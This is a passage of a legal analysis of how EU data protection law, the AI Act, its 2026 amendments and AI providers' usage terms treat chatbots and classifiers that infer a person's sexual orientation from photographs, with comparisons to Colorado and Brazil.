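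Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner (about €6.3 million) in December 2021 for sharing user data without valid consent. Grindr argued that using the app did not reveal a person's orientation with certainty, because women and straight people could download it too. The authority answered that being on Grindr strongly indicates that someone belongs to a sexual minority, and that this is enough for the data to count as sensitive under the law. An appeals board upheld the fine in 2023, as did Oslo District Court in 2024 and an appeal court in 2025.

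Grindr's user list is a far better clue to sexual orientation than the output of any face classifier, though Grindr was right that it isn't a perfect list of gay men. Companies that receive such data can also be liable. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of reports from the German news site netzpolitik.org, lists a record fine in 2026 on a Microsoft subsidiary over sensitive Grindr data.

### A colleague's photograph

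Suppose Anna, who works in an office in Berlin, uses her own account to upload a staff party photo of her colleague Ben to a chatbot and asks whether he is gay. Ben has never discussed his sexual orientation at work.

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Anna chose the purpose, so she would normally be a controller. But the regulation exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity", and asking at home out of curiosity probably qualifies, even if Ben would find it unpleasant.

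Anna would lose the household exemption if she posted the answer on a public page. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church worker had written on a website that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The judges held that publishing to an indefinite number of people wasn't a household activity and that the remark about the foot was health data. Anna would also lose the exemption if she used the answer at work, for instance to decide whom to send to a client in a country that punishes gay sex.

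The household exemption doesn't cover the chatbot company, because under Recital 18 the GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for people's household activities. If the company stores the conversation, checks it for abuse or trains on it, it is a controller for those purposes. Its role in the inference itself is less settled, because it can argue that it only carried out Anna's request. But it trained the model and chose which questions the model would decline, and that is a good argument that it helped decide how the processing happens.

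If the model answers "probably yes", the company has produced and stored a statement about Ben's sexual orientation. He hasn't consented or made anything public, so the two usual exceptions don't apply, and none of the others seems to either.

A refusal considerably improves the company's position because it creates no new statement about Ben. The GDPR still applies, though, because the company holds his picture alongside a question about his sex life. It needs a lawful basis under Article 6 to keep them.

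Given the ruling in C-252/21, Article 9 applies in much the same way when the model's answer is wrong. A wrong answer is also a problem because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that where developers expect a model to produce personal data, that output should comply with the accuracy principle. Ben could demand a correction, but to show that the answer was wrong he would have to tell the company his orientation.

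A photograph that shows only a man holding a drink may reveal nothing about his sexual orientation, and treating it as special-category data before anyone asks a model about him would be hard to justify. If the model then answers "he is probably gay," that answer plainly concerns his sexual orientation, even if the model had no evidence for it.

Ben has the right to ask the company what data it holds about him, object to their use, demand their deletion, complain to a regulator and sue for compensation. But he probably won't find out that Anna asked about him. If he does, the company may reply that it can't tell which of its stored pictures show him. The GDPR doesn't oblige a controller to identify people solely to comply with such requests, and searching every upload for Ben's face would require the company to run face recognition on all its other users' pictures. Ben can supply details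 that make it possible to identify him, and it may be easiest to get the date and account name from Anna.

Compensation is also uncertain. In C-300/21, a man sued the Austrian postal service because it had calculated that he was likely to sympathise with a particular political party, which he found insulting. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant must show damage, though national courts cannot require it to reach a minimum level of seriousness. If Anna told nobody, Ben might struggle to show much more than distress.

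### An employer, and a company that scrapes profiles

If Ben's employer uploads the picture, the household exemption doesn't apply. The employer is the controller, and the chatbot company usually acts on its behalf under a business contract. Asking Ben for consent wouldn't help much, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The GDPR allows some special-category processing where employment law requires it, but no ordinary employment duty requires an employer to know who is gay. Fines for breaching Article 9 can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

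An employer can infer a protected trait without asking about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research institute, gives the example of a courier company that tracks its workers' phones, notices that one worker regularly visits a clinic at lunchtime, and infers that the worker has a health condition. Under present law, this inference has the same protection as a doctor's note, even though the worker never disclosed the condition.

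A company that scrapes a million public profiles and labels each one by likely orientation has an even weaker case. A public photograph is not a public statement of sexual orientation, and the Schrems ruling suggests that even openly gay people haven't agreed to further profiling. The EDPB says that posting data online is not consent to scraping, nor is the absence of a file prohibiting it.

A company couldn't avoid data protection law by storing scores instead of labels. The Austrian postal service used location and other data to estimate which party people might vote for, and sold their addresses for political advertising. It was eventually fined €16 million, according to noyb. A list of people rated "72% likely to be gay" would be hard to distinguish from those party estimates.

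### How far should the category stretch?

If a partner's name is special-category data, a great deal of other information must be too. *What is in a name?*, a commentary on C-184/20 by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that Max, Alex and Pat are only names, and that the judges could have read the word "concerning" in Article 9 more narrowly. On that reading, a name might hint at someone's orientation without concerning it. A husband's or wife's name also reveals heterosexuality, so the court's wide reading, taken literally, would make most wedding announcements special-category data.

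Statistical inference makes the difficulty worse, because many facts about a person slightly change the odds that they have a sensitive trait. In Leuner's dating-site sample, 20% of gay women and 4% of straight women wore glasses. If 5% of women in such a sample were gay, knowing that a woman wore glasses would raise the estimated chance that she is gay from 5% to about 21%, which is higher than the example classifier's 17% precision at the same base rate. A rule that covers anything from which someone could deduce orientation has no obvious limit, and could extend even to an optician's customer list.

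The American law professor Daniel Solove argues that modern inference makes nearly all personal data sensitive, and that lawmakers should regulate data according to use, harm and risk rather than whether it counts as sensitive. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on Truth on the Market, a blog critical of European regulation, argues more broadly that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

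noyb defends the wide reading by pointing out that a rule limited to direct statements would protect someone who publishes that they have cancer, but not someone who keeps it secret and whose illness a company deduces. It also describes a woman who lost a pregnancy she had never mentioned online. Advertising systems had deduced the pregnancy and kept showing her products for a child of the age hers would have been. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt go further, proposing a "right to reasonable inferences" that would require companies to justify high-risk conclusions about people before acting on them.

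The critics are right that the category's boundaries are unclear, but most of their examples involve data that could reveal a sensitive trait. A chatbot that tells Anna that Ben is gay, or a company that sorts profiles by orientation, has actually inferred one. A law could ban both without covering the optician's list. The wide reading doesn't quite make this distinction, because under C-252/21 the ban applies regardless of what the controller intended. Regulators have so far had to use their own judgment, mostly in choosing which cases to pursue.

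### What regulators ask of AI developers

The closest thing to EU-wide guidance on AI inference is the EDPB's draft text on scraping, which it adopted for public consultation in July 2026. The draft covers private companies that collect web data to train generative AI, and one of the risks it lists is that a model could infer additional information about people. It doesn't cover users who ask a model about someone in a picture.

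Nobody can scrape much of the web without collecting some health data or evidence of people's sexual orientation. To address this, the EDPB drew on a 2019 judgment on search engines, C-136/17, in which the Court of Justice held that Article 9 binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB considers that this reasoning may help an AI developer if the scraping sufficiently resembles what a search engine does, the sensitive data are incidental, and the developer can't reliably detect them in advance.

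In return, the developer has to filter out such data before collection and delete any it misses as soon as it finds them. It should test the finished model and add output filters so that users don't receive information revealing special-category data. If such information still appears, the developer should act immediately, for example by restricting certain prompts. It must also be able to show that its measures work.

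These filters could overlap with OpenAI's refusals of ungrounded inferences, but the EDPB is at least as concerned with answers that the picture supports. A developer could therefore score 100% on OpenAI's test and still fail to meet the EDPB's standard. The search-engine argument also wouldn't help a company whose product is designed to guess sexual orientation, because obtaining sensitive data is the purpose of its processing.

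### The Digital Omnibus

A leaked November 2025 draft of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of changes to EU digital law, would have settled the dispute over breadth in the critics' favour. It limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a trait about a specific person. The accompanying recital gave sexual orientation as an example of a trait that would lose the extra protection when it could only be deduced. The recital also excluded information that didn't concern a person "with certainty".

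A chatbot's guess from a photograph is both deduced and uncertain, so the change could have removed almost all such inferences from Article 9. A regulator might have argued that once a model writes "Ben is gay", that sentence directly reveals his orientation, but the recital would have given companies a strong counterargument. noyb noticed that the draft reversed the wording of the Lithuanian judgment.

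The Commission dropped the limit before publishing its proposal later that month. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* calls the limit the most controversial proposal in the leaked version. Newman's *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025) reports that the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, was "quite relieved".

The published proposal kept a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. In *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor welcomed an exception for incidental and leftover sensitive data but asked for a clearer scope. They saw no need for a separate provision stating that AI companies may rely on legitimate interest, because the GDPR already allows this in some cases.

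The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Council's version of the exception as narrow. Special-category data may be present in training data only incidentally, and a company that finds any must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

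| Version | Does Article 9 cover deduced traits? | Special exception for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Yes, under the court's rulings | None |
| Leaked draft, November 2025 | Mostly no | Yes |
| Published proposal, November 2025 | Yes, the limit was dropped | Yes |
| Council position, October 2026 | Yes, no new limit reported | Yes, for incidental data |

The Council's text also lets companies process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the text assumes the companies' interests prevail, but Cornelißen says companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. Either way, the provision supplies a lawful basis under Article 6. A company that wanted to infer orientation would still need an exception from Article 9, and the exception for incidental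 data wouldn't cover an answer to a direct question.

Another change could matter more for photographs of strangers. The Commission had proposed that information should count as personal for a company only if that company can identify the person. A chatbot provider that received an unnamed portrait might then have claimed that the GDPR didn't apply. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the existing definition. But they added a rule that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, aren't personal for a recipient who can't identify the person. Advertising companies that received only ID numbers from an app like Grindr could try to use that rule.

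Employees in Ben's position might also find it harder to learn what their employer has inferred, because the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse access requests they consider unfounded or excessive. A European Trade Union Institute study, which *Digitaler Omnibus* lists among its reports from November 2026, concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data rights.

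None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then negotiate a common text with the Commission. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* published by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.

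## What the AI Act and the providers' terms forbid

The AI Act, an EU law passed in 2024, is more like product-safety law than the GDPR is. It bans some AI systems and some uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(g) is the ban most relevant to guessing sexual orientation. It has no exception for consent, so a company can't lawfully sell an app in the EU that guesses a man's orientation from his face, even to men who want to use it on themselves.

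### The ban, element by element

The article forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using a "biometric categorisation system" that sorts individual people by their biometric data to infer certain traits. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list five conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

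The ban's first condition is that someone supplies or uses the system. Supplying it for free counts if it is part of a commercial activity, and so does offering it through a website or as a download. The ban applies to "providers", who develop and market a system, and "deployers", who use one for non-private purposes.

The system must also be a biometric categorisation system, which the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as an AI system "for the purpose of" assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. The definition excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The European Commission's example is a filter that lets shoppers see a product on their own face. A social network that inferred users' sexual orientation from their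 photos to target advertisements couldn't use this exception, because showing advertisements doesn't technically require that inference.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it doesn't require that the data allow unique identification. Measurements of a face, voice or way of walking can therefore count even if they could never identify the person.

However, the guidelines do not count categorisation by clothes, accessories or social media activity as biometric. Someone who infers a woman's religion from her headscarf is therefore not using biometric data, but a system designed to infer religion from tattoos is banned. It is less clear whether make-up and glasses count as biometric, which matters because critics of the dating-site study argued that its classifier relied on them. A company might use that criticism as a defence by saying that its software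 detects eyeshadow. The defence would probably fail if the software works by measuring faces, because it would be very hard for the company to show that the measurements played no part.

The ban applies only if the system categorises people individually. It would not cover a camera that estimated the mood of a crowd without analysing anyone in particular. The Commission lists software that estimates demographics from faces as an example of individual categorisation, but *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, seems to place it outside the ban. The Commission's reading is better, because a program that reports "12% of visitors are gay" has usually had to label each visitor first.

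Finally, the aim must be to infer sexual orientation, sex life, race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The system doesn't have to be accurate, since the guidelines' examples include systems that only claim to detect such traits. Health is not on the list, although it is special-category data under the GDPR. A tool that guessed from a portrait whether someone had depression would therefore fall outside this ban. The European Commission says such systems count as "high-risk", meaning they are legal but subject to requirements such as risk management and human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed those requirements.

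### Exceptions, dates and fines

The article exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer may, for example, label the faces in a training set by race to check that no one group dominates it. Police may sort images of abuse by eye colour or scars to help identify victims. The exemption also mentions "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which is loose enough that a police force might claim it covers more. The guidelines don't support a broad reading, and they cite a separate EU directive that forbids police profiling if it leads to discrimination on sensitive grounds.

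The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security or defence, so an EU intelligence service could use an orientation classifier without breaching it. Systems built solely for scientific research are also exempt, which would probably cover a repeat of the Stanford study. A European company that sold orientation classifiers only to police forces abroad could argue that the Act does not apply because it never placed them on the EU market.

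The ban took effect before most of the Act. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from the German workplace-safety body KAN, dates the prohibitions from 2 February 2025 and places the penalties in a later group of rules. The timetable for *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act's formal name, starts that group on 2 August 2025. For the first six months, the practice was illegal but the Act's fines could not yet be imposed.

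Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99(6) sets the limit at whichever figure is lower. A start-up with €1 million in annual turnover that sold an orientation detector would face a maximum fine of €70,000, so an order to take the product off the market would probably hurt it more.

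The European Commission argues that because breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's largest penalties, authorities should interpret its bans narrowly, an approach that favours the company in doubtful cases.

### A face, a chatbot and a bedroom

A company selling a program that labels portraits "gay" or "straight" breaks the law, because the program meets all five conditions. An employer who runs it on staff photographs also breaks the law. Calling the program entertainment wouldn't make it legal, because its purpose would still be to assign people to those categories. Releasing it under a free licence wouldn't either, because the Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover prohibited systems.

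The GDPR lets people give explicit consent to the use of their sensitive data, so the man who wants to test the program on his own selfie raises the question of how the GDPR fits with the AI Act. The AI Act states that it doesn't affect the GDPR, and the Future of Privacy Forum therefore sees a possible conflict and asks for further guidance. The conflict seems smaller than that, because consent lifts the GDPR's own ban but doesn't entitle the company to process the data when another law forbids it.

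A general chatbot is a much harder case because its developer built it to answer questions of all kinds, not to sort people by orientation. Under the Act, the provider's own instructions, advertising and documentation determine a system's "intended purpose". The ban on putting a system into service also covers only doing so "for this specific purpose", words that don't appear in the Act's bans on manipulation and social scoring. On a literal reading, a company that offers a chatbot that will guess who is gay has not put a biometric categorisation system into service.

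The European Commission takes a stricter view. It says the prohibitions apply to general-purpose systems too, and that providers shouldn't market a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. It also says they should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards. But for bans tied to a specific purpose, including this one, it accepts that a provider may have to rely mainly on instructions and terms of use, and on acting when it learns of misuse. The refusals OpenAI trained into its models therefore go further than the Act clearly requires.

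An employer who asks the same chatbot to sort staff portraits by sexual orientation is in a weaker legal position than the chatbot's developer. The Commission interprets "use" to include misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it, and expects deployers not to bypass a model's safeguards. An employer who writes a prompt to sort faces this way and runs it on a folder of portraits seems to have created a system for that purpose, though they could argue that the definition depends on the system's purpose and that the chatbot's purpose remains general.

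Anna, the office worker who asked a chatbot whether her colleague Ben was gay, has no obligations under the AI Act if she was only curious, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. If she posts the answer publicly, she loses the GDPR's household exemption, but according to the guidelines, breaching data protection law doesn't by itself end the AI Act's exemption. Committing a crime does, so a blackmailer couldn't rely on the exemption, though a suspicious parent usually could.

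Even where the Act applies, proving a breach would be hard. If a chatbot calls a man gay from a party photo, it may have based that on his face, his shirt or the man beside him, and only the face is clearly biometric. An investigator could crop the photo and ask again, as researchers do, but the answer might change for reasons unrelated to what was cropped out.

In the last case, a company sells a program that infers people's sexual orientation from the books, posters and framed photographs in pictures of their bedrooms. If the program ignores any people in the pictures, it uses no biometric data and Article 5(1)(g) does not apply, even though guessing orientation is its only purpose. The GDPR would still treat the result as special-category data. Other parts of the AI Act, such as the ban on social scoring, could also apply, but only if someone used the results to treat people badly in certain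 ways.

| Case | Company that supplies the system | Employer that uses it | Private person, out of curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program built to guess orientation from faces | Banned | Banned | Exempt |
| General chatbot asked about a face | Expected to take precautions, but not clearly banned | Probably banned | Exempt |
| Program that judges bedrooms | Outside this ban | Outside this ban | Exempt |

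Because the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, it is strictest for inferences from faces, where the evidence of accuracy is most disputed. Rooms, documents and partners in an image often reveal more than a face does, but a system that uses only those is outside the ban. This limit makes some sense if the aim is to stop cameras from sorting everyone who walks past, since people can't hide their faces as easily as they can take down a poster. It makes less sense if the aim is to keep people's sensitive traits from being exposed.

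### The 2026 amendment and who enforces the Act

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the similarly named proposal to change the GDPR. The amendment kept the wording of Article 5(1)(g) but added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados.

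The new bans directly address general-purpose systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the law if its system produces such material as a foreseeable and reproducible result and lacks adequate safeguards, even if the provider never intended it. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the amendment, lists refusal training, output filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards.

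Lawmakers limited this rule to the new bans and did not extend it to chatbots that guess people's sexual orientation. A provider could now argue that Article 5(1)(g) doesn't require safeguards against misuse, because the Act makes that requirement explicit where it applies. The Commission could answer that the amendment only spelled out a duty its guidelines had already described. The provider's argument seems slightly stronger, particularly if courts read the bans narrowly.

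The amendment also allows providers and deployers of most kinds of AI systems, in exceptional cases, to process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A developer could use this to check whether its model treats gay and straight people differently. It would have to show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. It also couldn't share the special-category data with other parties and would have to delete them once it had corrected the bias, so outside researchers couldn't repeat the test on the same people.

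Who enforces the Act now depends on who made the system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. If a start-up builds an orientation detector on another company's model, a national authority is normally responsible. National authorities also deal with an employer that misuses ChatGPT, because the AI Office has authority over a user only if that user is also the provider or part of the same business.

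Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, even if it didn't affect them. This helps a little, because people like Ben rarely learn that someone has asked about them, and a colleague or a campaign group could complain instead. A national authority that suspects the provider of a system like ChatGPT of a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will act. The office can demand information and inspect a company's premises.

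### What the companies' own terms say

A company's terms of use can forbid more than the law does. They can ban inferring a sensitive trait, building a product that does so, or only harmful uses of the result. A rule against harassment, for example, covers using a guess about a colleague's sexual orientation to torment him, but not asking for the guess.

OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells customers not to use its services for the practices banned by Article 5, including "categorizing individuals based on their biometric data" to infer sexual orientation. This applies to individual users as well as businesses, although the Act exempts private use. OpenAI's summary of the exception is too generous. It seems to allow categorising people when the data come from lawfully acquired datasets in a setting such as authorised policing, whereas the Commission's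 examples concern sorting datasets by visible features.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which apply worldwide, forbid "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". Their privacy rules go beyond harmful use and bar customers from classifying people by personal traits or biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. Since personal traits don't have to be biometric, this ban could plausibly cover the bedroom program too.

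The July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which governed businesses that used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, had a broader ban. One clause closely followed the AI Act's wording on biometric data. Another barred customers from using the service "to infer people's sensitive attributes such as gender, race, nationality, religion", and didn't mention biometric data. Sexual orientation isn't among the examples, but "such as" means the list isn't exhaustive, so it could be included. That clause would cover the bedroom program. Taken literally, it would also stop an app from telling a blind user that a photograph shows a woman.

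Anthropic's usage policy of June 2024 was closer to the Act. It barred customers from using its model Claude in a biometric categorisation system that infers the same traits. The ban covered a product built to infer them from faces, but it is similarly unclear whether it covered a single question put to a general chatbot. It did not cover inferences from photos of bedrooms.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, was more general. It prohibited tracking people without their consent and violating their privacy rights, for instance by using their personal data or biometrics without legally required consent, but it had no rule specifically about inferring sexual orientation. The policy therefore required consent for such an inference where the law did, and added little where the law did not.

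| Terms | Inference itself | Product built to make it | Pictures without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Banned | Banned | Probably covered |
| Microsoft, July 2024 | Banned | Banned | Covered |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Banned within a biometric system | Banned | Not covered by this rule |
| Google, December 2024 | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

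Terms restrain users only if the company notices breaches and acts on them. OpenAI says that it monitors how people use its services and that violators may lose access, though they can contest the decision. In October 2025 the company reported banning accounts that appeared to be linked to the Chinese government, including one whose user had asked for help planning a system to track Uyghurs' movements. That case is close to the surveillance described earlier, but it concerned a written proposal and does not show how often OpenAI acts against people who ask about a stranger's photograph.

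Outsiders can upload a test picture and see whether the model refuses to infer a sensitive trait, but they can't see how many people got an answer or lost their accounts for asking. The AI Office could demand those figures in an investigation. There are good reasons to limit how closely companies watch their users, and the European Commission warns that efforts to detect misuse shouldn't become general monitoring.

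### After the download

The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce its terms by closing a user's account. Licences for these models vary widely. Meta's 2025 policy for Llama 4 forbids users to infer private or sensitive information about people, including health or demographic details, unless the law gives them the right to. Because this rule doesn't mention biometric data, it would apply to inferences from both the portrait and the bedroom. Meta also did not license the versions that accept images to people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans may use products that others build with those versions.

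Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that places no limits on what people use the software for. Someone who used one of these models to guess who was gay would not breach the licence, though they might still break the law.

A restrictive licence lets the developer end a user's rights and sue if the user breaches it. This can deter a company with a public product, because the company has customers and assets to lose and lawyers who check licence terms. But the developer has to find out about the breach first, and it receives no record of what people do with a model on their own computers. Even if it ends the licence, the user still has a copy of the model. A lawsuit from Meta is unlikely to deter a police force in a country that prosecutes gay men, or a blackmailer, who has already accepted a greater legal risk.

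The AI Act can apply both to people who publish open-weight models and to people who use them. A company that released an orientation classifier in the EU as part of its business would break the law even if it charged nothing. It is less clear whether a hobbyist who posted one online with no commercial aim would, because the Act defines the market in terms of commercial activity. A general open-weight model raises the same doubts as a general chatbot, and is harder to deal with because anyone can remove its refusals by further training.

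### Colorado and Brazil

Some laws outside the EU cover these inferences whether or not they come from a face. Privacy rules in the US state of Colorado, in force since July 2023, define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions about traits such as sexual orientation, religion or health that a company draws from personal data. The company generally needs the person's consent. For people over 13, it can proceed without consent only under strict conditions. For example, the purpose must be obvious to a reasonable person, and the company must delete the inference within 24 hours and not share it.

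Colorado's rules, unlike the EU's biometric ban, would therefore cover the bedroom program. They would not help Ben against his employer, because the state's privacy law doesn't protect people in their role as employees. The law also exempts many smaller businesses, based on how many people's data they handle and whether they sell it.

Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD) extends its rules on sensitive data to any processing that reveals such data and may harm the person. It lists "sex life" but not sexual orientation, though a court could easily read the first to include the second. The harm requirement is one answer to the complaint that almost any fact can reveal something sensitive. The rules would almost certainly cover a list of men whom software had labelled gay, but would rarely cover an optician's customer list.

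Both laws allow the inference if the person agrees, and both exempt purely private use, so Anna could ask her question in Denver or São Paulo too.
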